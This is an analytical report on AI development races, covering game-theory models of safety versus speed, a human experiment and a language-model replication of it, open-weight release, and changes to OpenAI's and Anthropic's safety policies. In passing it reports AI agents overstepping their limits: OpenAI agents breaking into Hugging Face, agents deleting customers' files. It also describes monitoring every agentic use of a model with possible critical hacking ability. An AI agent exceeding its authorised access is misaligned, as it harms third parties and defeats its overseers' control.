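When the probability that unsafe work leads to disaster is between 33% and 78%, all developers would do better if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work spreads because developers who cut safety beat those who don't. Han and colleagues recommend regulation to enforce safety in this range. The range grows with more developers, since a single unsafe one can take the prize from all the others.

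When the prize is far off and income along the way matters more, safe development usually spreads without regulation. If risk is low, the model implies that regulators should encourage risk-taking. That advice deserves caution because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average gains. By that measure, a developer's shortcut can look worthwhile even if it harms someone outside the race, such as a hospital.

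The developers in this model all compete equally with one another. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same race but gave a few developers many rivals and the majority only a few. Unsafe work became much less common. If real competition is like that, a regulator could achieve a lot by influencing the few companies with the most rivals.

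### Where the models disagree

The models differ on whether secrecy makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's progress usually adds danger, while in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model the effect depends on how decisive the race is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep a moderate pace. The results probably differ because firms in the older models decide only once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint. In a race that continues, firms can hold back together, but only if each can see that the other is doing so.

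The models also differ on whether a large lead makes the winner safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead never makes the winner less safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others that found the opposite when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also by Stafford and colleagues, finds that a state that has fallen behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. Whether it is safer for one country to be far ahead may therefore depend on how hostile the countries are.

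There is more agreement that extra competitors add risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

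The same model complicates the case for limiting computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But when there are few firms, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe, because they can put the extra resources into safety as well as speed. In that case, export controls on chips could delay a dangerous system but make it less safe when it arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in credible commitments. If one firm can convince the others that it will slow down and put more into safety, they should slow down too.

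### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them, and had each run a company in a version of the many-round race. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and unsafe 1.5 steps, and unsafe always earned more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players received 50 each. A winner or tied player who had chosen unsafe development could then lose all their points. The chance was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose unsafe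 in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's general willingness to gamble to predict unsafe choices. The results supported neither. People chose unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%. Yet in a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose unsafe would expect 27 points each at the 60% maximum and 7 at the 90% maximum, while two who always chose safe would get 59 each. So many participants were probably not working out their expected winnings.

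The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players behaved differently from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about how. One chart's caption describes more unsafe play at the higher risks, while the discussion and the regression estimates indicate less.

After finding no support for their hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe after their rival had done so. In one analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice. Another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being consistently riskier than others, found a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from one player reacting to the other.

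The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

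Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people act less safely than they would alone. The participants also risked only their own points and couldn't harm anyone else. A company's executives have lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider, and far more time to decide. The experiment gives some reason to think that unsafe behaviour spreads from person to person, but researchers would have to register that hypothesis in advance and test it in a new study.

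### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a second team, which included Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
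| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not play like the human group. Some people were cautious throughout, some were aggressive, and others copied their rival, while most models kept to a narrow range of patterns. Changing one sentence in the prompt to describe the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

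It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions that required updating the state of the race. They didn't run the full check on the seven models in the table, which may understand the game better.

The team also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 84% to 87% of the time. This doesn't disprove the theory that more competitors add risk, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players. The results are a poor guide to how an AI company, or an AI agent working for one, would treat safety, and are more useful as a warning to researchers who want to replace human participants with language models.

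### What open release could do to a race

None of the race models described above includes a decision to publish weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) mentions a model by Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel that does, with developers choosing how open to be while still competing. Applying the other models to open release is an inference, and they suggest it could either increase or reduce the pressure to cut safety.

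If a leading developer publishes its model's weights, the most direct effect is to shrink its lead, because rivals can study the model, build on it and train their own models on its outputs. If this raises the second team's capability from 0.4 to 0.8 in the earlier example, the lead falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the leader's safety from 0.75 to 0.25.

Open release could also make winning less valuable. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) assumes that a developer of an open model gives up direct revenue and gains mainly in reputation. Losing also does less harm to a developer if it can download the winner's model and build products on it.

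The closest formal treatment of a smaller prize is *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021). It extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues with a promise by every firm to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise acts like a reduction in enmity, so the winner chooses more safety. If the winner gives away half the prize, and firms consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 has the effect of an enmity of 0.5.

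However, in the model by Bova and colleagues, the promise doesn't change firms' safety if they see no value in the causes that receive the money. A smaller prize makes firms safer only if the difference between winning and losing shrinks relative to the value of avoiding a disaster. Open release would meet that condition if losing developers benefited from the published AI model, but not if it cut everyone's profits by the same proportion.

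The table combines both effects, with the reductions in enmity chosen for illustration.

| Situation | Lead | Effective enmity | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay closed | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Weights help the rival catch up | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| They also halve effective enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| They cut effective enmity by three-quarters | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

In this model, open release improves safety only if it reduces enmity proportionally more than it reduces the lead. In this example the lead falls by two-thirds, so halving enmity would not be enough, but cutting it by three-quarters would. Nobody has measured either effect for a real release.

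The effect on safety also depends on which company publishes its model. If the two leading developers keep their models closed and a company behind them publishes one, the gap between the leaders may stay the same while their customers get a cheaper alternative. The formula would then predict no loss of safety, and perhaps a gain. But it leaves out the possibility that the leaders would rush to stay ahead of the cheaper model.

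Three other effects seem likely to follow from the models:

- Open weights let more companies compete without paying for a full training run. Most of the models predict more risk from additional competitors, although Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results suggest that saving a few firms money could leave them more to spend on safety.
- Publishing weights shows rivals precisely what a developer can do. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this helps when luck plays a large part and hurts when a small advantage decides the race. It doesn't reveal the stronger models that companies may be using internally.
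- Once the weights are public, safety depends on everyone who runs the model as well as on the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too, because each side then gets less of the benefit from its own.

A separate kind of model covers how attackers and defenders compete after a release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a panel's estimates about five frontier models and finds that publishing an AI model leaves both sides having to keep improving just to stay even, while giving it to defenders first improves the overall outcome. This supports staged release but doesn't address whether open release makes developers rush.

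### Testing the assumptions

All the race models assume that safety slows a developer down, at least for a while. The experiment builds this assumption into its rules, so its results can't test it. Some safety work does take time, as when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. But carelessness can also slow a developer down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to stop training and using the model behind the attack. Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe work, once discovered, might lengthen the race, but their model doesn't include this possibility.

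Some safety work also helps to sell a product. Businesses want agents that resist hijacking, so a developer that improves this protection may gain customers. But few customers will pay more for a model that refuses to help someone else build a weapon. The conflict between speed and safety is therefore probably strongest when safety work protects people other than the customer, as it does for most of the misuse that people worry about with open weights.

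Another assumption is that one winner takes most of the reward. This fits today's market poorly, because several companies sell frontier models and open-weight developers catch up within months. Income earned during the race also matters a great deal to these companies, as in the version of Han and colleagues' race where safe work usually spreads. However, the race models are mainly about a future AI so powerful that being first would bring a lasting advantage. Believing in that advantage can lead developers to cut corners, even if they are wrong about it.

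The models differ most in who suffers when something goes wrong. In the experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show how a shared catastrophe can keep firms racing when they would all prefer to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also treats the danger as shared by both sides, in a race like the one between the United States and China.

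Many harms from open-weight models fit none of these descriptions. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to lock a clinic's files, the clinic and its patients suffer, while the developer may lose nothing and may never find out. That developer has less reason to be careful than any team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the winner loses everything in a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that competitors choose more safety when they would lose more in a disaster. Making developers pay for some of the harm could have a similar effect, but courts would first have to decide how responsible a developer remains after someone else has altered its model.

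## What competition has done to developers' safety practice

Companies rarely admit to skipping safety work because a rival was about to launch a product. Four kinds of evidence could still reveal it:

- A written rule that lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. The company has stated the link itself, but the rule changes nobody's protection until the company uses it.
- A dated change that weakens a policy. This counts only if the company gives competition as a reason or the timing leaves little room for another explanation.
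- An insider's account. Employees hear reasons that a company leaves out of its documents, though they may know only one team's work.
- A shortened test. This would be the most direct evidence, but companies seldom publish how long they tested a model.

The public record contains clear examples of written rules and policy changes, a few insider accounts, and very little about the length of tests.

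### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for models that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated "High" significantly worsens an existing danger and needs strong safeguards before release. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

The version of April 2025 covers the possibility that another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. If OpenAI can confirm that this has happened, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets three conditions:

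- OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must announce the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) put this more briefly for the public: "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the statement soon drew criticism.

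The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it probably would between two closed developers. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards but kept them more protective than its rival's, a rival with the same rule would have no grounds to relax its own.

The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival constrains it much less when the rival publishes weights, because almost any filter on OpenAI's service would meet it. The requirement not to increase overall risk would also be easier to meet, because attackers could already download a model with the same ability. But by the time an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, OpenAI usually has a stronger model, and relaxing the safeguards on that one would add risk. The clause therefore gives OpenAI more room to relax protection on its older models than on its newest.

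Rivals also affect how OpenAI judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, because its internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor. The provision that includes this factor does not require OpenAI to tell the public how much it counted.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter when it began in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. This commitment didn't depend on what other companies did.

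Anthropic removed it on February 24, 2026. The company's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

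Anthropic's decision to give up the promise is the clearest case in the record of competition changing a safety rule, because the company itself gives competition as the reason. But it acted in anticipation of careless rivals, and writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The change also doesn't prove that any model was released with weaker protection. Anthropic still plans to keep its existing biological safeguards, or stronger ones, whatever its competitors do.

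The loss may affect others more than it affects Anthropic's own models. In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow the company closely consider the change a broken commitment, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic can't keep. GovAI notes that such company frameworks served as a foundation for California's and New York's laws and the EU AI Act, so a weaker company policy could make it harder to argue for strong laws.

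The promise's replacement depends on competitors and applies mainly to "highly capable" models, those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
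| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

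A single open-weight developer close to the frontier could be enough to suspend both of Anthropic's commitments to delay, even if OpenAI and Google were careful. If that developer were about three months behind, Anthropic could hardly claim that no competitor would soon have a similar model. Once the weights were public, the developer couldn't stop anyone from altering the model, so it would struggle to argue that catastrophic risk was contained.

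### The threshold for automated research

These commitments became more pressing on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

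The threshold may have been close for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by July 15, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in Anthropic's private report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

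Anthropic had changed the definition of the threshold in April and again on July 8. The July version clarifies that the threshold isn't met if AI tools only keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic said the threshold had proved difficult to define, which is believable because nobody has measured such a thing before. But a company that can redefine its own threshold while approaching it needs outside reviewers, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers. Whether or not competition affected the safety decision itself, it limited what the public could learn about it.

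### Reasons companies gave for changing their policies

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allowed six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival's were weaker | A rival could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did |
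| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework | It didn't fit the definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic exempted more kinds of insider from the theft its security standard must prevent | The dangers in question didn't warrant it |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind sharpened its definitions of critical abilities | To match its measures to the severity of each risk |
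| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause | Rivals might continue without strong protection |

Developers mentioned rivals in explaining only two of the six changes. Competition could have influenced the others too, since a company under less pressure might have hired more testers instead of testing less often, but the documents don't establish that. Some of the stated reasons are also sensible. For example, a rushed test every three months could well be worse than a careful one every six months.

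Google's policy gives the least support to the idea of a race to the bottom. In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it would continue to apply protections before a model reached a critical level of ability (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added another set of levels to track in some fields. But according to Semafor, the head of Google DeepMind has expressed much the same worry as Amodei, that no single company can slow down without government involvement.

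### Testing time and safety reports

The most useful evidence about testing time comes from OpenAI's framework, in which the company wrote that it could now improve and release models more often than before, so it needed tests that could keep up. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model. It does slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts, when its safety group wants more evidence.

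This arrangement would let a company release models quickly with little expert testing, and a company that fears losing customers has a motive to do so. But OpenAI attributes its faster releases to new training methods that improve models without a long new training run. Automated tests can also catch problems that a small team of experts would miss. Showing that competition shortened the testing would require comparing the hours OpenAI spent testing similar models before and after a rival's launch.

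Anthropic's reporting schedule has a similar gap. The company publishes a full risk report every three to six months, not with every model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it decides what counts as significant. The public also learned from a document written for investors that Anthropic had met its research threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

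Companies further from the frontier have disclosed the least about their safety work. Z.ai reported no hacking or refusal results of its own for GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Racing to catch up could explain this, but so could a small staff or a lack of interest in publishing such work.

### What insiders say

Two people who had left Anthropic publicly described the competitive pressure in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that he had moved to Anthropic because he thought it was more cautious. Joe Benton, who had worked on a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers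 he knew felt their companies were "trapped in a race", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). These researchers think less conscientious people will take their place if they stop.

Both men gave up jobs at one of the most successful AI companies, so they had little to gain by exaggerating. Their accounts are good evidence of what staff believe but weaker evidence of specific shortcuts, because in the statements these reports quote, neither names a test that a company skipped or a safeguard it removed to beat a competitor.

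Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety, has listed actions by Anthropic that he finds hard to reconcile with its stated caution. The list, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, the February policy change, a legal compliance document with no binding rules on models used inside the company, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that his strategy is to raise standards by example, which works far better for a company at the frontier. But a company could use this argument to justify almost any acceleration, since falling behind would always count as a loss for safety.

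### Pressure from open-weight rivals

Open-weight models can put price pressure on closed developers. Kimi K3, for example, cost far less per task than Claude Fable 5, and any host can offer a published model without having paid to train it. A closed developer has to recover the cost of training and also pay for its filters and investigators. If it has to match a cheaper rival's price, it may be tempted to cut safety work that customers don't notice. No public accounts show that a company has done this.

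Looser safeguards can also attract customers. Amodei says that Anthropic's biological filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors, whom he doesn't name, advertise their models as more permissive. Downloaded weights are the most permissive option. Anthropic says it will keep the filters, so this is a documented case of competitive pressure that a company has so far resisted, even though the filters hinder work in a field its chief executive cares about.

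Developers lose more by delaying a release when competitors can imitate their models quickly. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June, after it had built stronger protection against hacking. Amodei says the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. The competitor that benefited was probably OpenAI, a closed developer, which released GPT-5.5 in April with a similar jump in hacking ability. Z.ai didn't publish GLM-5.3's weights until late August. If open-weight models trail by three or four months in future, a comparable model could already be free to download by the end of a wait as long as Anthropic's.

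### Distillation and the September accusation

Distillation lets a trailing developer skip many of the costly experiments behind a stronger model. Amodei argues in his July reply, published by Anthropic, that the method can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but can't take them past it. Distillation also lets them build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow.

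On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

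The Chinese defence has support in the American industry. As Willison points out, the July letter on open weights, which Microsoft led and OpenAI later signed, called distillation "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation". The letter distinguished legitimate uses from misappropriation, so its signatories could consistently object to a company that used thousands of false accounts to collect answers. The disagreement is partly over how the Chinese companies obtained the answers, so accepting distillation as a technique doesn't resolve it.

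Reuters quoted an American official as saying that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, which suggests that distillation matters a good deal to at least one developer.

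It is less clear that distillation pushes American companies to cut safety. Amodei says it is generally not a major commercial threat to Anthropic and that the company fights it mainly for national security reasons. He has an interest in making the fight look public-spirited, but calling distillation a major commercial threat would have given him an easy excuse for spending less on safety. Trying to block distillation can also support safety work, because a company has to search for networks of false accounts, and that search can uncover people misusing the model.

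### Evidence that competition hasn't lowered safety

Some companies have delayed releases or weakened products despite commercial reasons not to. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than it could have been, even though both companies compete with Chinese and American rivals. These steps were modest, but they show that neither company cared only about speed.

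OpenAI went further with Astra, a closed model it had not yet released. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

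The pause was narrower than the 2025 framework might suggest. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and it continued development under the new controls without stating whether they would meet the Critical standard. The announcement also came 17 days after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, when another incident would have been especially damaging. Even so, OpenAI chose to require stronger safeguards, although a rival's weaker ones would have given it a reason to relax its requirements.

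Customers don't always choose the cheapest model. Nagle and Yue found that most of the text on OpenRouter went through closed models, although open ones cost far less. A company whose agents delete a customer's files will lose business even if no regulator acts, but that pressure does little to protect people who aren't customers.

Competition can also expose weak claims. Anthropic had a commercial motive to test GLM-5.3's safeguards and found that people could remove them cheaply. Hugging Face, which distributes open models, disclosed the July attack before OpenAI announced its role. Rivals may choose tests that favor their own products, but they have more money and motivation to look for faults than most independent researchers. Published weights make testing easier because rivals don't need permission.

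### Attempts to relieve the pressure

A company that fears being overtaken may accept a limit if its rivals accept it too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the first call for a shared limit by a leading developer came on June 4, when Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for a coordinated pause. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

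On July 28, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the next day, more than 1,200 people at companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it (Nolan, 2026), including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not promise to slow down themselves.

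In a letter from early September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development. They argued that coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by the rush to build more capable systems.

Amodei took up the idea on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should make their models more capable at a slower rate, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. His plan has three parts:

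- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Anthropic committed to this alone and promised them desks, badges and laptops.
- The US government could let American companies agree on safety standards without breaking competition law.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that developers in China and elsewhere didn't speed up while American companies slowed down.

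Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to give evaluators similar access, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei's essay. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Agreement was easier because Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make models safe and let evaluators confirm it, not to stop training.

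Developers kept introducing new models. Meta announced Wonder in October, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated November 9, 58 days after the essay. These releases broke no promises, since nobody had agreed to a slower schedule. But the essay had not yet visibly slowed its author's company, Anthropic, which told investors the day after that report that it expected AI progress to reach twice its earlier pace.

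EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on outside evaluators by December 15 and a framework for the pace of development by January 15. If it decides not to publish the framework, it will explain why. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and wrote that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

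Two agreements ask companies for specific safety measures. President Trump called the White House accord of September 29 morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, stay optimistic and "police yourselves".

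Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

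| Initiative | Who accepted it | Does it bind developers of open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier | Employees, as individuals | No; it asks governments to act |
| Amodei's plan | Anthropic, with a promise from OpenAI on evaluators | No; others would have to join |
| White House accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Not legally, but it covers several companies that publish weights |
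| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Not legally; OpenAI's promises could cover its open-weight models |

Outside evaluators could be especially useful at a company that publishes weights, because they could object before the release became permanent. So far, only companies whose best models are closed have promised this kind of access. The accord at least sets the same expectations for American developers of open and closed models, but it doesn't cover Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, whose next releases could give an American rival a reason to relax its safeguards.
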